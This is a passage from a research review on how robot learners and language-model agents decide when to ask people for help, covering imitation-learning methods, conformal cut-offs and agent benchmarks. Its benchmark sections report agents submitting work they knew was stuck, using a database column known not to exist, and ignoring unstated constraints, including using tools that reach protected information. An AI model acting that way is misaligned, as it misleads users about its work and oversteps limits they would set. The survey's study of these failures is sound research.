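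ThriftyDAgger (2021) combines novelty, again measured by disagreement, with risk, a learned estimate of how likely the robot is to fail from its present position. The user chooses what share of steps the robot may ask about, and the method sets its thresholds to match. This limits the demands on the expert's time, but the right share depends on the task and falls as the learner improves. In the cylinder task, Firouzkouhi and colleagues set the share at 40%. All five runs that started from 1,000 recorded steps reached the expert's level, but only one of the five that started from 20,000 did. In the driving simulator, Cai and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger kept asking for help on a straight road the learner already knew well. Both accounts come from developers of rival methods, who also chose ThriftyDAgger's settings for some of these tasks.

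Cai and colleagues' method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, learns when an expert would want to intervene. An expert first supervises one or two drives. A model then learns to assign −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to learner actions that clearly differ from the expert's in the same situation. Training also passes high values back to the moments before a mistake, so the learner can ask for help before making it. As the learner comes to match the expert, fewer of its actions get high values and it asks less often.

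With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, this learner completed 82% of drives on new roads, close to its expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger completed 58%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and plain copying 33%. Without the backward passing of values, the learner completed only 57%, so its advantage seems to come from anticipating trouble. The expert was again a program. Cai and colleagues did not test human experts, who they note may give faulty demonstrations.

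### A cut-off with a guarantee

Each of these signals needs a cut-off above which the robot asks, and engineers have usually found one by trial and error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases and guarantees a chosen error rate. For example, a designer might accept an error rate of 10% when a robot has to choose between several plans and a model assigns each plan a probability.

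1. Collect 99 past tasks for which someone has marked the right plan. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right plan. A high score means that the right plan looked unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. In a new task, keep every plan whose score is at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%.
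5. If one plan remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask.

If the robot is told to fetch "the cup" from a table with two cups, it might assign a probability of 48% to the blue one, 41% to the red one and 11% to a nearby bowl. It then keeps both cups as options and asks which one the person wants. If the probabilities were 85%, 10% and 5%, it would fetch the blue cup without asking.

The guarantee comes from counting the places where the right plan's score in a new task could fall among the 99 calibration scores. It is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places: below all the scores, between any two neighbours, or above them all. Ninety of those places are at or below the cut-off, so the chance of keeping the right plan is 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model leads to a looser cut-off and more questions. But the new task must come from the same mix of tasks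 as the calibration cases, so that only chance determines where its score falls. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and it fails under distribution shift.

The 90% is also an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks. A robot might ask about 80 tasks out of 100, always with the right plan among those it kept, and act alone on the other 20, getting 10 of them wrong. It would have kept the right plan in 90% of tasks, but half of its unaided actions would have been wrong. The designer also picks the error rate, and the method doesn't check whether that rate suits the asking threshold's balance between the harm of an error and the burden of a question.

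KnowNo (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, was an early use of conformal prediction for robots that ask for help. A language model proposes plans in words, and the robot asks for help if more than one plan passes the cut-off set by conformal prediction. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any plan it chooses.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues use the same calculation to decide when a situation is new. Their score is the distance from the robot's situation to the fifth-nearest one that the expert has already labelled. After the robot finishes its attempt, the expert labels only the situations beyond the cut-off and doesn't need to take over in real time. The guarantee no longer holds once training starts, because the learner changes and each situation depends on the one before. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge this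 and treat the chosen rate as an adjustable setting. They set it so that roughly 93% of the situations reached by the first copy counted as new, and the share fell as labels accumulated. Recalculating the cut-off would have partly restored the guarantee, but it also kept the robot asking at a constant rate.

This learner needed 3.4% as many labels as DAgger to learn the double pendulum and 28% as many for the cylinder, fewer than any other method compared. On a one-legged hopping robot, it needed 37% as many as DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger needed 28%. The hopping expert usually fell over after a few hops, so its records included many situations that led to a fall, and a situation that is familiar from such records may still be dangerous.

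### An expert who changes the goal

All these signals compare the present with past demonstrations, so they can miss a change in what the expert wants. If a person decides to keep the cups on another shelf, the kitchen still looks familiar and copies of the learner still agree on the old shelf. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConformalDAgger to detect such changes from the expert's corrections.

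In a method by Zhao and colleagues, a robot predicts the expert's next action with a margin on either side, and asks for help when the margin is wide. When the expert acts, the robot widens the margin if the action fell outside it (a miss) and narrows it if the action fell inside. For a target of 10% misses, each widening is nine times as large as each narrowing, so the margin settles where one action in ten falls outside. Because the expert doesn't act at every step, the method gives more weight to actions at steps where the expert was unlikely to act. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches the target even if the expert's behaviour changes, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks end after a limited number of steps.

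The first test of ConformalDAgger used a simulated arm that carries a cup to the expert's preferred spot. The arm learned from ten demonstrations, then made two attempts of at most 100 steps in each of 15 rounds, and was retrained after every round. In the fifth round the expert switched to a different spot. The share of steps at which the expert gave feedback rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. At the switch, 40% of the expert's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's margins, while all of them fell outside EnsembleDAgger's. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger arm also followed the new goal more closely.

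The method did about as well as the methods it was compared with when the expert's goal stayed the same, and it had little or no advantage when only the arm's starting position changed. In a test with a real arm wiping a line off a whiteboard, a person gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes and then switched to zigzags. The robot asked for more help after the switch, and after retraining it produced a clearer zigzag than arms trained with the other methods. Zhao and colleagues judged the zigzags from the arms' paths and did not report a success rate.

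The robot could detect the change only because the expert sometimes stepped in unasked, with a probability of 20% at each step (Zhao and colleagues also tried 50% and 90%). If the robot had received feedback only on request, its margin would have been narrow, so it wouldn't have asked, and without feedback the margin would have stayed narrow however much the expert's wishes had changed. One of the Brisbane trainees wanted a supervisor who checked in regularly, and this robot needs one for much the same reason.

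### Showing the plan along with the doubt

In most of these systems, the robot discards its plan when it hands over control. The robot in Luijkx and colleagues' ASkDAgger instead shows the teacher its plan and reports that it is unsure, much as hospital trainees worked out a plan before phoning. The teacher can approve the plan or demonstrate the right action. The teacher can also relabel a rejected plan as a demonstration for another command. For example, if the robot was told to insert the red bolt but planned to pick up the yellow one, its plan can become a correct response to "insert the yellow bolt".

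The user also chooses a target, such as asking about 90% of the plans that would fail. To find the right cut-off, the robot needs to know how often it fails at each level of doubt, but it learns whether a plan was right only when it asks. Its records would therefore contain hardly any cases in which it was confident. Luijkx and colleagues make it also ask at random 10% or 20% of the time, and fill in the missing outcomes with a statistical estimate. In a test on handwritten digits with a target of 90%, the learner asked about 89.9% of its errors, compared with 62.8% without the estimate.

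According to the published figures, to catch 90% of its errors in the digit test, the learner also had to ask about roughly 45% of the images it would have got right, including those it asked about at random. These figures are averages over the whole of training, when the learner was still getting better at predicting its own errors.

Luijkx and colleagues then trained simulated arms on four tasks: two kinds of packing household objects, packing shapes, and putting blocks in bowls. They trained ten arms for each method and task, with 300 demonstrations each, and compared ASkDAgger with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and a version without plan-sharing. ASkDAgger did as well as the others or better on commands used in training, with fewer full demonstrations from the teacher. It did clearly better on commands about objects, shapes or colours that no training command had named, and relabelling accounted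 for a 62% improvement in the average score on these commands. But in three of the four tasks, some of the "unseen" items were present as distractors during training. When the robot mistakenly planned to pick one up, the teacher could relabel the plan, which gave the robot a demonstration with an item that later appeared in the test.

It is less clear how much work the method saves a human teacher. Luijkx and colleagues timed one 45-minute session in which a real robot arm put coloured bolts into a model engine. Approving a plan took 3.7 seconds and demonstrating the right action took 7.0. With the arm's movements and other delays included, an approved plan took about 37 seconds and a new demonstration about 40. Relabelling added about 8 seconds, since the arm didn't have to move. If approving, relabelling and demonstrating were equally tiring, ASkDAgger would have required more effort from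 the teacher during training than competing methods, though it would still do better on the unpractised commands.

*VR-DAgger* (2026) instead saves the teacher's time by waiting until a robot has failed. It then finds the three moments when the robot was most uncertain and shows the teacher short clips of them to correct. The teacher doesn't have to watch the whole attempt, but also can't step in to prevent the failure. If the robot was confident when it went wrong, the clips may not include the mistake.

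### An unclear instruction or a missing skill

A robot can be uncertain because it doesn't know how to do something or because it doesn't know what the person wants. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) measures both kinds of uncertainty with a single signal. It uses a diffusion policy, a type of robot controller that starts from a random action and repeatedly removes what it estimates to be noise until a usable action remains. The method samples many positions around the robot's gripper and checks which way the controller would move each one. If the directions lead to separate targets, or scatter, the robot asks a person to steer it for a few steps. The signal requires no extra model and no expert during training.

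They measured how many steps of help a simulated robot needed to succeed every time.

| Task | Source of difficulty | Steps in a full attempt | Help needed | Help needed by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | The robot trained only on a red cube | 77 | 16.9 | 30.2 |
| Stacking cups | The cameras don't show the alignment well | 148 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Opening a drawer | Nothing says which of three drawers | 115 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

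The operator steered for four steps at a time, so lifting an unfamiliar object took about four requests. The operator gave the same kind of help in all three tasks, even though the robot in the drawer task already knew how to open a drawer. A single word such as "top" would have told it what the operator took eight steps to show. The robot can also ask for help when it sees two separate targets, even if either would be acceptable.

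Yuan and colleagues designed Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering to tell these cases apart. It works as follows:

1. A diffusion policy proposes ten plans.
2. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what the cameras would show, simulates the result of each.
3. A model that handles both images and text describes each result in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole".
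4. A second such model estimates the probability that each result is what the person wanted, with "none of the above" as a further option.
5. A conformal cut-off determines which options remain.

If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it queries a person in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it defers by asking a person to take over the controls. A recording of what the person does is then used to teach the robot the missing skill, by training a small additional model that corrects the original policy.

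A task involves two or three such decisions, and each depends on the earlier ones, so single decisions are not exchangeable. Yuan and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by its worst decision. With an error rate of 15%, the right options are kept at every decision in at least 85% of tasks, provided new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

The second model also tends to be overconfident. Given the instruction to put a block in "my dominant-hand side hole" and ten plans that all use the right-hand hole, it favours that hole without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model list the instruction's possible meanings, with a probability for each, before it evaluates the plans. Prompting the model to reason step by step worked less well because it then treated nearly every instruction as ambiguous, which often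 led the robot to ask for help almost every time.

The tests on a real robot arm involved placing a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. The table shows success rates, each based on 20 attempts.

| | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, unclear | Block, clear | Block, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Checks its plans but never asks | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
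| Also asks clarifying questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Also learns from a person taking over | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| EnsembleDAgger with the same kind of learning | 40% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Expert-gated help with the same kind of learning | 50% | 55% | 30% | 40% |

For clear instructions, most of the improvement came from checking the plans before acting, which doesn't involve a person. Clarifying questions helped mainly with unclear instructions. The gain of 15 percentage points amounts to only three attempts out of 20, but it appeared in both tasks, and in a simulated task the rate rose from 25% to 55%.

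The robot also needed less physical help. A person had to intervene for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when the person decided when to step in and 16% with EnsembleDAgger. For the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. These percentages count a clarifying question as a single step, which may understate the effort of answering it. They also leave out the effort of watching the robot when the person decides when to step in. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the simulated results and their descriptions are correct. If the world model predicts that a block will slide into a hole when it would actually jam, the robot may go ahead without asking.

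### Asking only when the expert can help

The robots' experts could nearly always do the task, but some learners have experts who often fail. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied web agents, programs that do tasks on web pages by clicking and typing. The student was a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the teacher was GPT-4o, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2024. The teacher completed 84 of 125 short tasks from the MiniWoB benchmark, and the student alone completed 30.

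When the student fails, it looks up the most similar earlier failures for which it called the teacher and calculates how often the teacher succeeded, giving more weight to closer matches. It asks for a demonstration if that rate is high enough, or if it has too few similar cases to judge. The rate estimates q, which in the rule for learning to defer is the expert's chance of being right. But the student has already failed by then, so the demonstration can help only with later tasks.

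The full system made 22.6% fewer calls to the teacher on average across two benchmarks and two training methods. Zhang and colleagues also shortened the demonstrations to their most useful parts, which cut the computation for training by about half. They describe the success rates as comparable, but on MiniWoB the results depended on the training method. With one method, successes rose from 37.5 to 40.5 tasks on average while calls fell from 87 to 65. With the other, successes fell from 44.5 to 40.5 while calls fell from 76.5 to 63.5, so some of the skipped calls might have taught the student something.

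This student, the ConformalDAgger arm and the ASkDAgger learner all depend on some feedback that they would not have requested based on their own estimates. The learner may call the expert because it lacks evidence, the expert may step in unasked, or the learner may ask at random. They need this feedback because a learner that consults the expert only when its own signal is high cannot find out where that signal is wrong.

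### Patient experts and short tasks

The experts in these studies were unusually easy to consult. Cai and colleagues used trained programs as experts, as did Firouzkouhi and colleagues. In the simulated ASkDAgger tasks, the teacher was a program that tried each plan, checked whether it worked and reset the scene. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a person would answer every request. Counts of requests from such experiments are a poor guide to the burden on a human supervisor. A person may need time to understand the situation after each interruption and may answer the fiftieth request less carefully than the first. Luijkx and colleagues call for studies of the mental load on participants.

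These experts could also nearly always fix the problem. He and colleagues note that their robot succeeded almost every time when it had enough human control, so the only question was how little help it needed. Their measure therefore can't show how a robot should treat advice that may be wrong.

The tasks were short as well. An arm carried a cup for at most 100 steps, and Yuan and colleagues' robot made two or three decisions per task. In the worst case, compounding error grows with the square of the task's length, so a signal that catches enough mistakes over 100 steps may not catch enough over 10,000. The consequences of a mistake also appear almost at once in a short task, as when the block fails to go in. If a mistake were discovered only days later, the expert would find it much harder to tell which step had needed help.

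Finally, the researchers knew what would go wrong because they had arranged it. They replaced a cube with a hammer, moved the goal, or didn't specify which drawer to open, and in several studies they chose the cut-offs after trying them on the same kind of task. The robots dealt with only two bins, two holes or a few bolts, so a designer could list nearly everything that might cause doubt. Nobody could write such a list for a household robot, and these experiments don't show how often one would fail without any of the signals rising.

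## Tests of language-model agents that may ask or hand back a decision

A language-model agent can express its doubts in words, so its designers don't have to list every possible doubt in advance, as they do for a robot choosing between two bins. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have a tool for asking the user questions. Researchers test whether agents ask at the right moments by taking a task that an agent can do, removing something it needs, and seeing whether it asks or guesses.

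### Tasks with three to five gaps

In April 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, released the most detailed test of this kind. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describe its 300 tasks. Half ask the agent to change the code of a real software project, and half ask it to write a database query that answers a question. Trained annotators put three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all:

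- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A question asks about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently.
- Contradictions (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The agent can put questions to a simulated human, played by another language model (Llama 3.3 70B) that has a list of the task's gaps and the answer to each. A question about a listed gap gets the answer, and any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question about two gaps gets an answer to only one. The simulated human never guesses what the agent needs from a vague question, as a human colleague might. According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, the instructions told every agent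 that a knowledgeable person was available and that it should ask about anything it couldn't work out.

Agents find most gaps only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and could ask questions. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models that couldn't ask passed it at most 5% of the time, and at least one model came close to 90% once it had all the answers. They also rejected any gap that an experienced engineer could fill with a standard default, such as three retries. This makes failures easier to interpret, because an agent that fails probably needed to ask. But the pass rates don't show how often ordinary work calls for a question, which would require records of everyday use. In ordinary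 work a sensible guess is often right, and the user may prefer it to an interruption. Every task also has gaps, so agents aren't tested on whether they can recognise complete instructions and proceed without asking.

### Fifty questions for four answers

An agent could find many gaps by asking about everything. To discourage this, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

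Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In their example, a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which resolve one gap each. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. The score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, precision and the score would both have been 80%.

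When each useful question resolves a different gap, the formula simplifies to twice the number of gaps found, divided by the number of questions plus the number of gaps. Here that is 8/55, again 14.5%. One more useless question therefore lowers the score as much as one more gap that the agent misses, but few users would weigh them equally. If a missed gap wastes a day's work and a question takes a minute to answer, a user should prefer an agent that asks far more questions than would maximize its Ask-F1 score.

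### Scores with and without the answers

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026. The first two columns of figures give the share of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | All information given | Must ask | Gaps found | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
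| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

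The drop is large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four in about 14% of attempts, and will do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks is close to this, so its score fell from 90.7% even though it found most of the gaps. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives less than 1%, far below its actual 17.3%, so it probably found all the gaps in some tasks and hardly any in others.

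All four models found fewer than 40% of the gaps in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution and miss that the project needs a different one. A database question about "overcrowded" schools has no usual solution, so the gap is easier to see.

### Where the agents went wrong

An agent leaves a written record of its work, so a reader can sometimes tell why it didn't ask for help, which is rarely possible with a trainee who stays silent. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, checked samples of the classifications by hand, and found that each model family tended to fail in its own way.

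The two GPT models mostly failed at the first step, noticing the gap. They asked between one and two questions per task, and 76% to 89% of their reasoning failures on database tasks came from consistently applying a wrong belief. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 had information that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the live database, but used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

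Claude more often noticed that something was wrong and carried on regardless. Trinh and colleagues report on one class of failures, in which the agent pursued the wrong aim or made something up. When Claude had no way of asking for help, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in nine of 20 such failures (45%). When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20. The pattern seems to persist when help is available, but there are very few cases. In those eight, Claude either thought it could manage or didn't consider a question worthwhile.

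Gemini had trouble with the fourth step, asking a question that the expert can answer. It asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than any other model, but only about a third were on target. Claude had the same trouble with code, where it asked 4.7 questions per task and about a quarter were on target.

### Newer models and firmer instructions

Scores have risen since the first tests. In the paper's fuller results, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the coding tasks and found 55% of the gaps, compared with 1% and 27% for GPT-5.4. On the database tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 27% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39%. Over both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 passed 29% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%. Scale AI gives margins of error of about five points either way for the leading models, so neither is clearly ahead overall.

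A test in which nobody answers questions gives some indirect evidence about models from late 2026. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 60 vague engineering requests, such as "Make this faster", and graded the models partly on whether they noticed risks that the request left out. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, passed 32.2%. Models may therefore be quickly getting better at noticing gaps, although the grades also depend on code quality and the honesty of the final report.

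How much an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The first HiL-Bench tests used a research harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial ones. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code, so part of the failure is due to the harness's design rather than the model.

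The researchers then added a second tool for asking and gave firmer instructions. When Codex was warned that it "MUST ask" or it would fail the task, it went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and its pass rate reached 53%. With the same instructions, Claude Code's pass rate reached only 12%. Claude Code had tended to infer answers from the existing code instead of asking. It improved when the instructions forbade this, but its best result was 15%.

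Nobody retrained GPT-5.5, so it could evidently already find many of the gaps and ask good questions about them. By default it either didn't look for gaps or was too reluctant to ask about them. Claude Code seems to struggle more with the second step, judging whether it can close a gap alone. But telling an agent to ask is bound to help when every task has gaps. Trinh and colleagues did not report how often Codex asks needless questions when it has the same instructions and a complete task.

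### Rules that nobody mentioned

Some gaps in the instructions do not stop an agent from working, and these seem the hardest to notice. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each. The goal was unclear or missing in two versions, the context (such as which data source to use) in two, and the constraints (such as which files the agent must leave alone) in two. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 attempts in all.

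When the goal was incomplete, agents finished the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions. With incomplete constraints, they finished only 2.1 points less often but obeyed the constraints 73.0 points less often. An agent that doesn't know what to produce will get stuck, which is a clue that something is missing, but one that doesn't know about a ban can finish the job without difficulty.

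Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each attempt in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. Suppose an agent asks in 30% of its attempts, succeeds in 20% of those, and succeeds 70% of the time with full information. Answers would then raise its overall success rate by 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 15 percentage points. By this estimate, answers could have helped agents complete a good deal of unfinished work but would have prevented few of the broken constraints. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models.

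Counting every broken constraint as a failure to ask may be harsh, since an agent can't obey a ban it doesn't know about. But some tasks included tools that gave access to protected information, and a careful employee would probably check before using those.

### Asking a user who leaves things out

In the tests so far, researchers removed information deliberately. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to play users who describe a task in their own words. The agents worked on 74 tasks in a web browser. Some tasks required looking things up on live websites, and others required an action on a copy of a real site, such as sending an email or hiring a freelancer. The agents received each task once in its original wording and once from each of four simulated users, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. They could ask the simulated user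 up to five questions.

Nine models met 69% of the requirements on average with the original wording and 44% when a simulated person made the request. Few of the models asked many questions. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question when a simulated person made the request, and the share of all its questions that concerned a requirement the user had left out.

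| Model | Asked, information tasks | Asked, action tasks | Number of questions | About an omitted requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |

Users left out the most on the information tasks, where the agents asked the least. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% concerned an omitted requirement, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably worthwhile, because users had sometimes requested a review before anything went out. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of the cases with such a request, mostly to confirm, and in only 16% of the cases where the user had told them to act. Confirming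 at the user's request requires no judgement about when to ask, because the user has already decided.

Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. It met 42.1% of the simulated people's requirements, compared with 43.4% before, a difference well within the margin of error. On action tasks in the original wording, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass.

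The questions didn't help because most of the drops in score were ones that no question could have prevented. Of the cases in which a model scored lower with a simulated person than with the original wording, only 17% were due solely to requirements the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent worked on what the user asked for and still got something wrong, and in 11% it stopped because the user wanted to check a draft, which the automatic scoring counted as a failure.

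The simulated user was also a bad expert. In the main experiment, 78% of its answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. In one case the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated people said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so all four attempts failed. With the original wording, the agent passed without asking anything. Under the rule for learning to defer, an agent should ask this user less often, so the forced-question experiment is weak evidence about what would happen with a real user.

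### Choosing between acting and escalating

To get help in these tests, an agent has to notice that something is missing and phrase a question about it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested only the decision to hand over, by letting eight models either act on a prediction or escalate it to a person. The models made yes-or-no predictions about recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest had cancelled, whether a lender had approved a loan, or whether readers had judged a comment toxic. In most of the tests, the prompt included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The language model made its prediction, saw it again, and then chose whether to act on it.

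DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different accuracy figures to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Two other models escalated so readily that their estimated rate stayed above half even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

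These prompts did not specify how bad an error or an escalation would be, so none of the thresholds was strictly wrong. A threshold of 53% suits a user for whom an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and one of 92% suits a user for whom an error is about 12 times as bad. Someone who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would switch from a cautious assistant to a bold one, probably without knowing it.

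To test the second step, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, and underestimated it in most of the others. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of comments. Changing its threshold to correct one of these errors would make the other worse. This method is valid only if a model treats its own doubts as it would treat a figure in the prompt, which may not be true. Researchers can also ask agents to forecast their own success, and the next section covers those results.

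DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, so the right threshold was 75%. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Also told the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
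| More reasoning, no costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the cost, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

A model that isn't given the costs can match the threshold only by luck, so the first and third rows are a baseline rather than a test of judgement. In the last row, both models had the two numbers they needed and time to compare them, but still chose wrongly 13% to 21% of the time.

How often the models escalated also depended on the subject of the decision. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, they escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, whether or not they had an accuracy figure.

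### An object behind the blocks

Sometimes an agent understands the request but needs the user to change something in the world. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that can interpret images. In one set of pictures, toy blocks hide an object, and the model can name the object, say that it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. The models named the object correctly 98.3% of the time when it was in plain view, but only 8.2% of the time when it was hidden. Most of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, never named a hidden object correctly. Like HiL-Bench, *ProactiveBench* was designed to test cases that call for a request, so De Min and colleagues removed pictures that the models could often get right at first sight.

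Some of the smallest models asked most often. To test whether this was because they were better at noticing when they needed help, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as asking to rewind a drawing. Three of the models then made far fewer requests, but LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna chose the absurd requests 49% of the time, up from 37% for the useful ones. It apparently chose any available option over "I don't know". Hinting that a request might help raised the models' average accuracy over seven kinds of picture only from 17.5% to 25.8%. In 16% of cases the models kept making requests until the attempt ran out, and never gave the right answer.

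The models that answered "I don't know" detected that the object wasn't visible, but they didn't ask for the change that would have revealed it. Counting abstention as success would have hidden this failure.

### What the trained models were given

Trinh and colleagues conclude that models can be trained to judge when to ask, and the other two groups that trained models also report large gains. We need to look at what the training supplied to see what the models learned.

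For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model much weaker than those in their main tests, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end, the model also received the share of gaps it had found. A model that found three of four gaps with three questions and asked three irrelevant ones would score 3 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.35.

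Under this scoring, asking is worthwhile even when a question will probably miss. With four gaps, a successful question earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for the final share, and an unsuccessful one loses 0.1. If h is the chance that a question hits a gap, asking raises the expected score when 0.55h is greater than 0.1(1 − h), or when h is above about 15%. Both precision and recall improved with training, even though this scoring could have taught the model to ask indiscriminately. The model also passed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks improved on coding tasks too, and vice versa, though by less than one trained on the same kind of task.

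Trinh and colleagues take this transfer as their best evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer does show that the model learned more than facts about databases. But both kinds of task always contain three to five gaps, created under the same annotators' rules, and the same simulated human answers the questions. The model could have learned simply that something is always missing and that narrow questions get answers. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to test the model on tasks with nothing missing and see whether it stopped asking.

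DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a different method, training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation behind the asking threshold. The model reads the accuracy from the prompt, multiplies the error rate by how many times worse an error is than an escalation, and escalates if the result is above 1. The trained model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases, even on film ratings, which it had never seen in training.

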